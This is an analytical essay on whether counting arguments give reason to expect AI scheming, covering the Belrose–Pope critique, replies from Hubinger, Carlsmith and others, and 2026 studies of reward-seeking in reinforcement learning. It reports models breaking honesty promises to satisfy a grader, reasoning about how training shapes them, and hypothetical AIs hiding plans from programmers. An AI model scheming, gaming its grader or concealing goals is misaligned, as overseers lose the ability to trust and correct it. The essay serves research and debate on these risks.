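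Each of the three methods assigns equal probability to each of its possibilities. The question has no answer until someone specifies how the chord is chosen, and the same is true of a question about a "random" high-scoring model.

Belrose and Pope conclude that the principle is invalid in general, but their objection to the strict counting argument doesn't require that conclusion. Even someone who accepts the principle for dice needs a reason to apply it to an AI's goals rather than to its behaviour or to the numbers in its network.

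One commenter on their essay answered that the choice of weighting hardly matters, because most goals are misaligned under any reasonable one. But another commenter pointed out that similar reasoning seems to rule out things AI systems already do. AI assistants follow instructions in languages missing from their instruction training, although there must be countless ways to follow instructions in English and fail in Portuguese. A weighting meant to predict misaligned goals first has to predict cases like this correctly.

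### Whether there are goals to count

One might be able to keep the counting argument for scheming while rejecting the one for overfitting. The philosopher Michael Huemer suggests applying the principle of indifference only to whatever does the explaining. If an AI's goal explains its behaviour, one could then treat goals as equally likely without treating behaviours as equally likely. The overfitting parody would fail because it counts behaviours, but the scheming argument would not.

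Belrose and Pope reject this because it depends on what they call goal realism, the view that an AI's goals are more fundamental than its behaviour. Goal realists, as they describe them, picture a planning engine with a separate slot for a goal, so that changing the goal would smoothly redirect the engine. Belrose and Pope prefer goal reductionism, the view that an AI learns many habits suited to different situations, and that people describe these habits as a goal when that summarises them well.

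They argue that a separate goal slot would be wasteful, because a network that could pursue any goal would have to keep information that is useless for its present task. They also argue that an internal objective may not describe what a system does. In their example, a hospital uses a language model to propose plans for an operation, and a second program picks the plan least likely to lead to a malpractice lawsuit. If the hospital generates more and more plans, it will get ones that exploit quirks of the second program, such as cleaning the operating room constantly and never operating, rather than one for blackmailing its administrators into cancelling all future operations.

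Their third argument comes from a debate about evolution. Frogs snap at flies and at small black dots. The philosopher Jerry Fodor thought there had to be a fact about which one a frog was really aiming at, and that natural selection couldn't settle it. Belrose and Pope reply that there is no such fact. Evolution only had to produce frogs that behave well in the situations they are likely to meet, and Belrose and Pope think training faces the same easier problem.

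The reply works for a frog in a pond, but the difference between flies and dots matters if someone moves the frog to a laboratory and flicks black pellets past it. The worry about schemers is how they would behave in situations that training didn't include.

Reductionism doesn't rule out schemers either. Behaving well until an opportunity for power arises, then seizing it, is a pattern of behaviour, and a reductionist can ask how likely training is to produce it. Carlsmith thinks AI goals will probably be a messy tangle rather than something stored in a separate slot. If Belrose and Pope are right about goals, there is no list of goals to weight equally, so the strict counting argument loses one possible justification, but this doesn't make schemers less likely.

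### Counting programs and network settings

Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, thought the parody went wrong at an earlier point, by treating the simple solution as a single possibility when there are many ways to implement it.

Suppose that a one-megabyte computer file can represent a network. A program that memorises its training data might need half the file to store the answers, which leaves 4 million bits free. A program that has learned the rule might need only a thousandth of the file, which leaves 7,992,000 bits that could be filled with comments or nonsense. Each free bit doubles the number of possible files. If we give every file equal weight, a program that has learned the rule is 2<sup>3,992,000</sup> times as likely as one that memorises. We would therefore expect networks to generalise if we count files, but to overfit if we count functions.

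The mathematical version of this idea uses a machine that reads zeros and ones from a tape and runs them as a program. There are infinitely many possible programs, so they can't all have the same probability. Instead, a fair coin toss determines each digit on the tape. The machine stops reading at the end of a program, so no complete program can also be the start of a longer one. The chance that the tape starts with a particular 3-bit program is 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2, or 1/8. For a program of *L* bits it is 2<sup>−*L*</sup>, so each extra bit halves the probability. The preference for short programs follows from treating zeros and ones equally, without a separate assumption that short programs are better.

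Suppose that four functions fit the training data and that each has just one program. The lengths are stipulated for the example.

| Function | Program length | Equal weight for each function | Weight from coin tosses | Matching 8-bit tapes | Resulting probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple rule | 3 bits | 1/4 | 1/8 | 32 | 8/9 |
| Exception A | 7 bits | 1/4 | 1/128 | 2 | 1/18 |
| Exception B | 8 bits | 1/4 | 1/256 | 1 | 1/36 |
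| Exception C | 8 bits | 1/4 | 1/256 | 1 | 1/36 |

Of the 256 possible 8-bit tapes, 36 start with a program that fits the data, and 32 of those start with the simple rule. That gives the simple rule a probability of 8/9, compared with 1/4 when each function counts equally. Both calculations use indifference, but the first applies it to tapes and the second to functions, just as the three answers to Bertrand's question apply it to different things.

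The lengths also depend on the programming language. If a language needed 8 bits for the simple rule and 3 bits for one of the exceptions, the probabilities would swap. Mathematicians often ignore this dependence because translating between languages adds only a fixed amount to every program's length. Carlsmith isn't convinced that the fixed amount is too small to matter here.

With real networks, one can instead count settings of the parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The number of possible settings is finite because computers store each parameter with limited precision. Developers also start training from random settings, which gives this count a physical basis that a count of goals lacks. Many settings produce the same function. Carlsmith discusses experiments by Chris Mingard and colleagues in which random settings produced simple functions more often than complicated ones.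 A theorem called the Levin bound gives a similar result, that the probability of a function is at most a constant times 2<sup>−*K*</sup>, where *K* is the length of the shortest program for it. Carlsmith finds the experiments more informative than the theorem, which he suspects is nearly empty because, once a distribution is fixed, one can always devise a code that gives its most likely members short descriptions.

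The addition example therefore doesn't refute a counting argument that counts programs or network settings. Neither does another parody, in which Belrose and Pope argue that an overfitting network can be very simple because it can give the same answer to every new problem. Such a network would still have to store the answers to its training problems. In the addition example, storing 992 arbitrary answers takes about 14,000 bits, even without recording which problem each belongs to, while the rule for addition takes far less.

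### Whether shorter programs scheme

An argument can predict generalisation correctly without predicting scheming. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argued in a comment on the essay that counting and simplicity are two descriptions of one consideration. Statements like "the goal is aardvark" and "the goal is abacus" far outnumber "the goal is helpfulness". A program is also shorter if it contains only "the goal is" and takes whatever random bits come next as its goal than if it has to specify helpfulness.

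This version of the argument is valid, but its conclusion depends entirely on the lengths of two parts of a program, and nobody knows either length. Suppose honest and scheming programs differ only in these two parts. An honest program needs *g* particular bits to point to the intended goal. A scheming program needs *s* particular bits for the extra reasoning involved in scheming, but it can leave the goal bits to chance because almost any goal will do. Schemers are then 2<sup>*g*−*s*</sup> times as likely as honest programs. If *g* is 14 and *s* is 4, the odds are 1,024 to 1 in favour of schemers. If *g* is 4 and *s* is 14, the odds are 1,024 to 1 against them.

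Carlsmith gives reasons to think *g* is small. He assumes that a model with a trillion adjustable numbers uses at most 1 percent of them to represent at least 10,000 concepts as complex as honesty. Each concept then takes up at most a million numbers, a millionth of the total. A schemer saves less than that, because it has to understand honesty to fake it. An honest model needs extra information only to make that concept its goal. Picking one concept out of 10,000 takes at most 14 bits, which by his earlier reckoning might be equivalent to 14 steps of gradient descent.

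Scheming might add more length, since the model has to work out when to behave and when to stop. Byrnes replies that anyone discussing powerful AI has already assumed a model that can plan and deceive, so these abilities shouldn't be counted again as extra length for schemers. If he is right, *s* is small too, and the difference between the lengths may not matter much.

The weighting also doesn't account for how long a program takes to run. Deception takes extra computation, because a schemer has to keep track of both the truth and its cover story. Carlsmith thinks this disadvantage probably outweighs any advantage from simpler goals, although he isn't sure that either is large. Byrnes accepts that the extra computation is evidence against scheming but says it might be tiny.

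Belrose and Pope go further and argue that the known inductive biases of networks count against scheming. An inductive bias is a training method's tendency to pick some solutions over others that fit the data equally well. Networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change slightly, whereas a schemer has to change its behaviour drastically on subtle evidence that it could escape. They add that deep networks work like collections of shallow ones, which would struggle with long chains of if-then reasoning. The point about sudden changes is still reasonable, but the one about depth has become weaker now that models write out long chains of reasoning before they answer.

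They conclude that the chance of scheming arising spontaneously is perhaps 0.1 percent or less. Their objections to the counting argument can't support a figure that low, because refuting an argument for a claim doesn't show that the claim is false. The figure has to rest on their evidence about inductive biases, which they present only briefly.

### Evidence from training

Experiments can test what each of these versions assumes about training. In one simple experiment, an AI agent playing a video game earned reward for reaching a coin at the right-hand end of each level. It learned to run right and ignored the coin when the experimenters moved it. A commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay noted that putting the coin somewhere else in a couple of percent of the training levels fixed the problem. Endless strange rules still fit the altered levels, yet the agent learned to go for the coin. If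 every function that fit the training levels were equally likely, the agent should have learned one of the strange rules both before and after the change.

Several studies from late 2026 look at reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a task and training strengthens whatever the higher-scoring attempts had in common. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses the Price equation, which biologists use to explain changes in how common a trait is. One part of the equation depends on how strongly the trait is associated with success. Suppose half of a model's attempts at arithmetic include a check, and 60 percent of the checked attempts succeed, compared with 40 percent of the rest. If training copies attempts in proportion to their success, checking rises from 50 to 60 percent of attempts. The study tracked features inside a model while it learned to solve school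 mathematics problems. A feature's initial correlation with reward predicted whether the feature would grow or shrink better than it predicted the size of the change.

*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) states that in each batch of attempts, training strengthens a behaviour in proportion to π × *A*, where π is the share of attempts that show the behaviour and *A* is how far those attempts score above average. The Beam developers found that a behaviour's prevalence before reinforcement learning and its advantage in reward together predicted its later course better than prevalence alone.

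The counting argument is about models that score equally well, so *A* is the same for schemers and non-schemers. Under the formula, whichever is more common at the start then gains more weight. If 2 percent of attempts come from scheming and 20 percent from honest effort, and both score equally far above average, honest effort gains ten times as much weight. The starting shares matter, as the counting argument needs them to, but they depend on what the model learned earlier from human writing and example answers, and counting possible goals or functions can't determine them.

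A low starting share doesn't guarantee safety. *Physics of RL*, a mathematical toy model, compares reasoning about how to get reward with behaviours that earn reward without such reasoning. However rare the reward-seeking reasoning is at first, it can come to dominate if the training tasks are varied enough, because it works on all of them. In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues set out a general framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common, and tested it on several kinds of reinforcement learning. The framework also predicts that more varied training, for the same amount of computing, favours strategies that work everywhere, such as reward-seeking. These results are a problem for any argument that relies on a favourable count, whether of schemers or of honest models.

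The most direct evidence about motives comes from *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026). The researchers took saved copies of OpenAI's o3 model from different points in a training run that included no safety training. They trained one copy on invented documents claiming that its grader, the automated process that scores it, rewards finishing the task, while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. They trained another copy on documents with the two preferences reversed. Then they gave both copies a coding task that the models could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest.

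A copy from late in training broke its promise 87 percent of the time if it had learned from the documents that the grader rewards finishing the task, and 9 percent if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For an earlier copy, the figures were 40 and 24 percent, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points during training.

This counts against the hope that a model which behaves correctly in training has the right goal in every way that matters. The late copy's honesty depended on what it believed would earn reward. The copy may also be harder to correct than the agent in the video game. Moving the coin corrected that agent because running right no longer earned the reward, but a model that correctly predicts what its grader wants will keep earning reward no matter how varied the tasks become, as long as the grader is accurate.

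The result doesn't favour the strict counting argument, though. Højmark and colleagues state that their measure doesn't distinguish a model that wants reward for its own sake from one that seeks reward as a means to later power. If o3 was coming to want reward for its own sake, it belonged to one of Carlsmith's narrow, non-scheming classes, and training had produced one of the specific goals that are improbable under the argument. If it sought reward as a means to later power, it was scheming, and the result would fit the argument's conclusion.

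The effect may not be general either. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried the method on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. Differences between the models or their training might explain this, and one failed replication on a different model doesn't overturn the result for o3. But it is a reason not to assume that reinforcement learning always has this effect.

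A schemer also has to think about how training will change it. Højmark and Newman (2026), in *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, found this kind of reasoning in GLM-5.3 without having tried to elicit it. The model sometimes considered that a bad action now might be reinforced and make similar actions more likely later. This makes it more plausible that models can scheme, which both of Carlsmith's versions assume. But in the paper's examples, the model seemed to be protecting the goals it thought its developers intended.

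## Whether the 2024 critique of the counting argument hit its target

Belrose and Pope's parody refutes a counting argument that gives every function equal weight, but not one that counts programs or network settings. Whether they refuted the counting argument therefore depends on which version people had put forward by the end of February 2024, when *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* appeared. Several of the people whose arguments were at issue joined the discussion below it.

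The two earlier texts that matter most are Carlsmith's report and Hubinger's *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (2022). Belrose and Pope quote from Carlsmith's report, which was published about three months before their critique. Hubinger's text is the edited transcript of a talk he gave while working at MIRI, and "deceptive alignment" is his term for scheming.

### The complaints

Hubinger wrote that Belrose and Pope would have almost no chance of passing an ideological Turing test on his view, which means stating it well enough to be mistaken for someone who holds it. He granted that some people would make the simpler argument they had attacked, but told them "you're definitely not rebutting my position". In effect, he accused them of refuting a weak man, a real version of the argument but not the strongest one.

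Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, called the essay's section on counting a straw man. He pointed out that Carlsmith explains the four-step argument quoted there without endorsing it. He also doubted that any serious earlier argument had assumed equal weights, because almost all of them use terms like "complexity" and "bits", which suggest a measure of description length. He was more sympathetic to what Belrose and Pope wrote about goals and simplicity.

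Carlsmith was the friendliest of the three. He thought arguments about scheming had received far too little direct attention, and said that if they all turned out to be bogus, he would have to lower his estimate of the danger. But he rejected the claim in Belrose and Pope's conclusion that they had surveyed the main arguments for scheming.

### What Carlsmith had written

Belrose and Pope introduce the counting argument as a central reason to expect schemers in Carlsmith's report, and they accurately quote his strict version of it. But Carlsmith goes on to give more weight to the hazy version.

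They discuss the hazy version later, but they introduce it by saying that Carlsmith emphasised it in comments on their draft. It was already on page 17 of his report, the same page from which they took the strict version, but a reader could easily suppose that he produced it in response to their criticism.

This is misleading, but it isn't a straw man, because they quote the hazy version accurately and try to refute it. They also had a reason for treating the two versions together, arguing in the discussion that both assume something close to equal weights and that the strict one is at least precise about the process it describes.

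Carlsmith defended the hazy version by extending his restaurant example. Suppose Bob's city has 1,000 Chinese restaurants, 100 Mexican ones and one Indian one. Someone who knows nothing about his tastes should take seriously the possibility that he ate Chinese food on Saturday. She then learns that he played golf last week in a city with 1,000 cinemas and 100 golf courses. If she had guessed what he did there by counting venues, she would have been wrong, but it isn't clear that she should now change her mind much about his dinner.

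Carlsmith thinks it would have been reasonable to give overfitting substantial weight before anyone had tested it. To use the test as evidence against schemers, a critic would have to identify something that training favours and schemers lack. Carlsmith said he would happily give counting arguments less attention if someone had direct evidence of this kind.

The golf example favours counting. If Bob had ignored the numbers every time anyone checked, she should stop relying on them for restaurants too. Belrose and Pope's evidence falls between these cases. Networks generalise well on many tasks, but all of those results concern one failed prediction, that networks would overfit.

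Carlsmith also named two arguments that the essay leaves out. In one, which he thought was possibly the most common, a model acquires a long-term goal for reasons unrelated to gaming its training, and only later realises that behaving well would serve that goal. In the other, training is improving a model whose goal earns less than full reward, and the nearest goal that would earn full reward is a schemer's. Both depend on the path that training takes from one model to the next, which plays no part in counting arguments.

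Belrose and Pope had some excuse for omitting the two arguments. In a footnote, they quote Carlsmith's statement in his report that some form of the counting argument underlies most of the other arguments for scheming he knows of. In the discussion, he still accepted that the variety of possible schemer goals plays some role in both omitted arguments, but he denied that they simply restate the counting argument.

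The critique only partly answered Carlsmith. It refuted outright an argument he had set out but didn't rely on. It also gave him a reason to trust the hazy version of the counting argument less, but it didn't answer the rest of his case. Belrose and Pope's very low estimate of the chance of scheming requires those other arguments to fail as well.

### What Hubinger had said in 2022

A defender of Belrose and Pope's essay, replying to Greenblatt, cited Hubinger's talk as proof that a serious researcher had made the counting argument. The essay doesn't quote the talk. Hubinger had introduced counting in the talk as a first pass at measuring simplicity, which he described as asking "how many models are in each model class?"

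His example is a God who wants humans to follow the Bible, and who could get this from three kinds of people. Jesus Christ follows it because he shares God's values. Martin Luther wants to work out what the Bible tells him to do and then do it. Blaise Pascal doesn't care about the Bible but follows it to stay out of hell, so he is the schemer.

Hubinger then counts essentially one Christ, because there is only one way to have exactly God's values. He counts more Luthers, because they can follow different but equivalent Bibles, or different copies of the same one. He counts a huge number of Pascals, because they can care about anything over the long term. He concludes that it probably takes fewer bits to specify the Pascals.

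Belrose read the counting argument as a count of functions, grouped by the goal they correspond to. Hubinger replied that the counting arguments he likes "are and always have been about parameterizations rather than functions", meaning that they count settings of a network's parameters. His three examples can be checked against both readings.

| Model class | Hubinger's count | Read as a count of goals | Read as a count of network settings |
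|---|---|---|---|
| Christ | Essentially one | Fits | Doesn't fit, because many settings can produce the same goal |
| Luther | More than one, including followers of two identical Bibles | Fits if the two copies could later come to differ | Fits |
| Pascal | A huge number, because any long-term goal will do | Fits | Gives no total, because some goals may have many more settings than others |

One participant raised the problem in the first row, asking how Hubinger could have been counting settings if he thought there was only one saint. Hubinger answered that the text was a transcript of a talk in which he had explained an argument at a very high level.

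Greenblatt's point about "bits" doesn't settle the matter. Among 1,024 equally weighted models, picking out one takes ten yes-or-no answers, or ten bits, while picking out a group of 512 takes only one bit. A larger group therefore takes fewer bits if every member has the same weight, whether the members are functions, goals or settings. Hubinger seems to reason this way when he infers that Pascals need fewer bits because there are more of them.

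Other parts of the talk support him better. Shortly before the count, he defines simplicity by how complex an algorithm is to specify in the network's weights (its adjustable settings), and compares this with the length of a piece of code. Earlier, he cites experiments by Mingard and colleagues as evidence that the functions random weights produce mostly explain what training favours.

Just after the count, he gives what he calls a slightly more concrete version of the same argument. It compares only the simplest goal in each class, so the number of possible goals no longer matters. He assumes that all three kinds of model need the same knowledge of the world and the same ability to plan, and differ only in the length of their goals. A Christ model's goal must fully describe what its developers want, so it gets longer as their wishes get more complicated. A Pascal model's goal only needs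 to be something like "paperclips over the long term".

According to a footnote, someone in the audience asked whether "model space" meant what the models do or their parameters. Hubinger said that the two don't correspond exactly, because a network can implement the same function in several ways, but that "it's pretty close". He added that he usually meant one or the other.

A commenter in 2024 cited this exchange as evidence that Hubinger had been thinking about parameters for quite a while. It supports Belrose at least as well. If functions and parameter settings corresponded almost one to one, counting settings would wrongly predict overfitting, just as counting functions does. Hubinger's answer to the parody depends on simple functions being implemented by vastly more settings than complicated ones. He was replying off the cuff to a question about another part of the talk, so the footnote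 doesn't prove that he believed anything different in 2022. But a reader could not have learned from it that the difference between functions and settings was crucial.

When a participant pressed Hubinger on this, he objected to being psychoanalysed and said he had far more evidence than anyone else about what he thought. That is true, but under Walton's rule his earlier words still determine what he can claim to have argued in public, and those words allow both readings. Hubinger later conceded that he might have given a misleading impression in the talk.

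### Whether the critics attacked a steelman

Belrose denied that she had chosen a weak version of the argument. She thought that counting functions was the most natural reading, that arguments counting settings, programs or circuits were all much weaker, and that she had therefore attacked a steelman.

This point has some merit. It is easy to see why more goals would suit a schemer than an honest model, but nobody has shown that more parameter settings would produce a schemer. Suppose there are 1,000 schemer goals for every honest one, but 5 settings produce each schemer goal while 10,000 produce the honest one. The honest settings then outnumber the schemer settings by two to one. Hubinger himself said that researchers don't understand the parameter space well enough to count over it effectively.

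So the argument about functions starts from a better-supported premise than the argument about settings, whose premise is uncertain. But it isn't a stronger argument, because its inference from "more" to "more likely" fails in the addition example, and the argument about settings does not fail there.

Belrose also knew about the other version. She told Hubinger in the discussion that she had seen him make counting or simplicity arguments about parameters before. She didn't think any of them worked, but she took them more seriously than the argument about programs he had just given.

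Alex Turner, an alignment researcher who had read a draft of the essay, said the draft had explained the mistake as counting functions instead of settings. He thought the published version was weaker without this explanation. Hubinger said he would have been much happier with the draft's explanation. Belrose replied that she thought the mistake was reasoning from indifference at all.

Greenblatt had made the same point about Hubinger's meaning to Turner and Pope when he commented on the draft. He said he had shared those comments with Belrose too, but she had never seen them. Most of his complaint would have been resolved if the essay had included one more sentence saying that the parody applied to counts of functions and that some defenders counted something else. He later asked for a clarification like this.

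Hubinger's side also had a problem, because nobody could point to a careful statement of the better version of the argument. Turner had discussed the essay's ideas with dozens of people, and none had mentioned an argument like Hubinger's about programs. He asked how anyone was supposed to have known about the "real" argument.

Hubinger answered that the argument about programs wasn't his real reason for expecting deception, and that he had used it only to show where the essay went wrong. If so, Turner's conversations are weaker evidence than they seem, because they suggest only that few people argued from programs. Some people may still have argued from settings, and Turner had expected Hubinger to reply with an argument of that kind.

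Supporters of the critique then asked for links to a valid counting argument. One commenter searched the forum's older posts and found several very different arguments for scheming. Carlsmith had discussed parameters under the heading of simplicity but thought the arguments were weak in various ways. Ronny Fernandez and Nate Soares of MIRI had discussed how parameter settings map onto functions in a recent dialogue, though the commenter suspected that Fernandez had changed his version of the argument after talking to Pope.

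Greenblatt wrote a new version of the argument in the comments. He argued that a capable network has to make many predictions about the distant future but needs to compute something that closely tracks reward only once. If its goal attaches to one of its predictions more or less at random, the goal is therefore more likely to be long-term. He called this argument vague and hand-wavy, and it also assumes, among other things, that the model can do well enough in training only by deliberately aiming at high reward. Belrose and Pope's essay could not have addressed this version, because Greenblatt wrote it after the essay was published.

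One participant told Hubinger to spend time on clearer arguments because people might be basing significant life choices on misunderstood ones. Hubinger agreed that his arguments were easy to misinterpret. He also accepted that it was "a pretty fair objection" to ask why he hadn't written anything more careful and formal, and explained that he was busy with experiments. He had no duty to write a more careful version, but critics can't refute one that doesn't exist yet and can only avoid claiming that they have.

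Hubinger misdescribed his opponents as well. He wrote that the reasoning in the essay didn't correspond to any well-defined mathematical object, and compared it to denying that 0.999… equals 1. Turner answered by quoting a precise claim from the essay, that training is nothing like picking at random from the representable functions that fit the data. Greenblatt, who had called the section a straw man, agreed that this claim could be made mathematically valid. Hubinger said he was happy to apologise if he had misinterpreted anyone. He maintained that functions were the wrong thing to count, which was a reasonable criticism but different from his original one.

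The critique doesn't refute the argument Hubinger says he has always had in mind, which counts parameter settings. Belrose and Pope hadn't attributed any counting argument to him, and someone who knew only his talk could fairly have read it as they did. But they wrote as though they had refuted counting arguments in general, and at least Belrose knew of one that their parody didn't apply to.

### Turner's memo and the kind of training

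In March 2024, Turner published a companion memo, *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*. He had written it for a retreat, drawing on the draft of Belrose and Pope's essay, and he kept the draft's explanation that the counting argument counts the wrong things. To fix the argument, he wrote, someone would have to estimate how much of parameter space leads to scheming, allowing for the many ways of implementing each function. He thought this would be very hard in advance for future systems, and added that some arguments can't be fixed because they are simply wrong.

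In the memo, Turner also replied to Hubinger, who had agreed that nobody understood the space of parameters well enough. Turner didn't see how Hubinger's arguments could then have been about that space. But people often argue about things they understand poorly. Hubinger's admission is a good reason to think his argument is weak, though it isn't evidence that the argument was about functions. Turner invited him and others to publish something better, and wrote that he considered the case closed until they did. That is a sensible way to decide what to believe, but it can't establish what Hubinger meant.

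Besides the counting argument, Turner criticised a passage in Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which says that reinforcement learning typically involves creating a system that seeks to maximise a reward signal. Turner answered that in modern methods, reward controls how strongly each update changes the network, and that nobody had ever used it to train a system that deliberately sought to maximise reward. The 2026 results on o3 would make that last claim hard to defend today.

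Turner cited the page where Bostrom describes reward, so he wasn't criticizing an invented view. An error in that description may show that Bostrom was careless in an influential book, but it doesn't refute the argument for scheming, because a system that wants reward for its own sake isn't a schemer in Carlsmith's sense.

The memo and the essay also differ in scope. Developers first train a language model to predict enormous amounts of text, which is called pretraining. They then train it further, for example by rewarding answers that people rate highly. Turner claimed only that the prominent counting arguments give almost no reason to expect scheming from pretraining followed by light further training of this kind. He excluded systems that developers train to be autonomous agents.

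Belrose and Pope did not make Turner's exception. Their 0.1 percent figure was for "future AI systems", and they wrote that virtually all AIs, including those trained by reinforcement learning, learn to mimic patterns in data. Carlsmith's estimate was for goal-directed models trained on varied tasks with long horizons, which is close to the case Turner left out.

These differences confused the discussion. One supporter of the critique accused another participant of switching hypotheses by bringing up models that developers train directly to achieve goals. Hubinger objected that nobody had established that the question was only about pretraining, and said he was most worried about what happened afterwards. The supporter apologised for misreading the comment and agreed that training a model aggressively on outcomes might well produce persistent goal-directed reasoning of some kind.

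Hubinger's earlier statements support him on this point. In the 2022 talk, he guessed, without much confidence, that pretraining alone would not make language models deceptive. He added that this could change if developers then trained them for something complicated like human approval.

Turner and Hubinger therefore disagreed less about pretraining than the exchange suggests. The case Turner set aside has become the usual one, because the leading developers now train their models to carry out long tasks as agents. Turner declined to argue against the possibility of scheming in those models, so citing his memo for that argument misuses it.

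### The popular argument

The best evidence that people used the simple version comes from those who had reason to deny it. Hubinger conceded that some people would make it. Another commenter, who had occasionally used counting-style arguments, thought that Belrose and Pope had basically refuted a mediocre but "relatively-commonly-presented" version, and that a different version worked.

Hubinger's talk had probably helped to spread the strict counting argument. He gave it at Anthropic, at the research organisation Redwood Research and to trainees in alignment research, and he linked to the transcript from his forum profile. Newcomers could also read a summary, *Distillation of How likely is deceptive alignment* (2022), which lists Hubinger in its acknowledgements for his feedback and repeats the comparison with a God who wants people to follow the Bible. A listener who remembered mainly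 that there are more Pascals than Christs would have come away with something very like the strict counting argument.

The concessions are enough to show that critics didn't invent the simple version and that it wasn't confined to a few anonymous comments. But none of this evidence shows how many people believed it, or how much it contributed to their fear of scheming. Turner's dozens of conversations don't show this either, since he reported only what people hadn't said.

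The critique clearly refuted the popular version of the counting argument, which was useful if Turner was right that unsound arguments of this kind were shaping AI policy proposals in Washington. It wasn't a weak man by Alexander's definition, because that version was common. But it became one by Aikin and Casey's definition when Belrose and Pope, having refuted that version, concluded that there was very little reason left to worry about schemers.

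## Clarifying an argument or changing it: the dispute over specifying human values

Hubinger said that his counting arguments had always been about network settings, but the transcript of his talk allows another reading. Authors often explain an old argument this way after someone has criticised it. The explanation is a clarification if the early text supports it, and a revision if it doesn't. If Daniel says he meant "will probably" in the one sentence where he wrote "will", he is clarifying, because the sentences around it support that reading. If nothing in his article suggested "probably", he would be revising his claim, even if he had privately believed the weaker one all along.

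The most useful evidence of whether an author has clarified an argument or changed it is a passage from the time that makes sense on only one reading. The author's conclusion can also help, because it may depend on one reading rather than the other. An author's later memory is weaker evidence, since someone who has held a view for years can easily believe they published it when they didn't. If the early text doesn't address the question, the later explanation adds to the argument without contradicting it.

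MIRI and its critics have disagreed since 2023 about whether MIRI has clarified its arguments about human values or changed them. Critics said language models had shown one of those arguments to be wrong, and MIRI's researchers replied that they had never made it.

### Understanding, specifying and caring

Three claims are easy to confuse in this dispute:

- **Understanding:** an AI will not understand what people value.
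- **Specifying:** nobody can write down, or extract from data, a usable function that says which outcomes people value.
- **Caring:** an AI will not care about what people value, even if it understands it.

Someone can understand a person's values without caring about them. A con artist, for example, knows exactly what his victim values and uses it against her. The difference between understanding values and specifying them is less obvious. If an AI understands human values but lies about them or stays silent, its developers can't use what it knows. Solving the specification problem would give them a way to score any outcome they describe. They could then try to make that score the goal of another system.

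One defender of MIRI's position explained why getting an AI to care about human values might be much harder than getting it to understand them. False beliefs lead to errors, so an AI with a defect in its reasoning will make bad predictions in many fields at once, but an AI that is indifferent to people can still predict the movements of planets perfectly. A critic replied that developers choose what training rewards, so they can penalize bad behaviour as well as bad predictions. They can, but an AI that was hiding its real goals would also behave well in training.

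### What Barnett argued

Matthew Barnett, who later co-wrote *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, published *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (Barnett 2023) in October 2023. He argued that MIRI's researchers had expected it to be hard both to specify human values and to make an AI care about them, and that GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading language model, was evidence that specifying them was easier than the researchers had thought. He wrote that the researchers had never expected an AI to lack an understanding of human values, and that critics who claimed otherwise were attacking a straw man.

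His evidence was that GPT-4 gave reasonable answers to ethical questions and generally did what users intended. He expected that developers would soon be able to ask a similar model whether an outcome was good or bad and get answers about as reliable as an ordinary person's. They would then have an adequate "human value function". He didn't claim that GPT-4 cared about human values, and he accepted that getting an AI to care about such a function was a separate problem. He concluded that MIRI's researchers should probably think alignment somewhat easier than they had before.

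### What MIRI's researchers had written

In Yudkowsky's *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), someone in a wheelchair tries to get his mother out of a burning building with an Outcome Pump, a device that keeps resetting time until a specified outcome occurs. It doesn't accept instructions in English, so he shows it a photograph of her and sets it to favour futures in which she is further from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and hurls her body into the air. If he forbids explosions, she falls out of a window and breaks her neck. Yudkowsky concludes that there is "no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality".

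Yudkowsky's essay doesn't make the understanding claim, because the pump has no beliefs. It does argue that people can't safely write down what they want as a list of conditions, which is half of the specifying claim. Yudkowsky calls a project to draft careful wishes futile, but he doesn't discuss extracting values from data. He says a safe genie would have to share the wisher's values, but not how hard it would be to build one.

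Bensinger's 2013 essay "The genie knows, but doesn't care" answers people who thought that any machine clever enough to be dangerous would know what its makers meant. He agrees that a superintelligence would know, but argues that its programmers have to set its goals much earlier, when it is a simple "seed" program that can't yet understand an instruction such as "be friendly". They have to spell out friendliness in code, and if they make a mistake, the system keeps it even after becoming clever enough to recognise it.

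Barnett points out that this genie cares a great deal about the goal its programmers gave it, but not about what they meant. In his reading, the AI in this essay is indifferent to human values because the programmers failed to specify them. Bensinger largely accepted that interpretation. He added that he had written the essay before he worked at MIRI, and that some of its points now seemed false or confusingly put.

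In *The AI Alignment Problem*, Yudkowsky (2016) asked a Stanford audience a similar question: if you could formally specify the preferences of an arbitrarily powerful agent, could you get it to move one strawberry onto a plate safely? The question assumes that the agent will have whatever preferences you specify, so the remaining difficulty is knowing what to specify.

The abridged transcript, MIRI's *AI Alignment*, uses an example from the Disney film *Fantasia*, in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron. Yudkowsky gives a robot with the same task a score of 1 if the cauldron is full and 0 if it is empty. Its owner also cares about many other things, and would subtract 10 points if the workshop flooded. Suppose the cauldron is 99 percent likely to be full if the robot stops at the usual point, and 99.9 percent likely if it pours in more water and floods the workshop. The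 robot keeps pouring because 0.999 is higher than 0.99, but the owner would score that choice at about −9.

Yudkowsky then tried to repair the goal by telling the robot to change the world as little as possible. But a robot told to cure cancer with minimal impact might make sure the patient still dies, so that the death statistics stay the same. He told the audience that researchers couldn't even work out how to say "low impact". He was making the specifying claim again, about a much smaller task than describing all human values.

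The understanding claim doesn't fit the talk, which describes an AI that understands its programmers well enough to deceive them. In a later passage that Bensinger quotes, programmers have built an AI to produce smiles. The AI suggests injecting people with heroin, and the programmers forbid it. As it becomes more intelligent, it realises that they wouldn't want it to alter people's brains either, so it hides its plan to do so.

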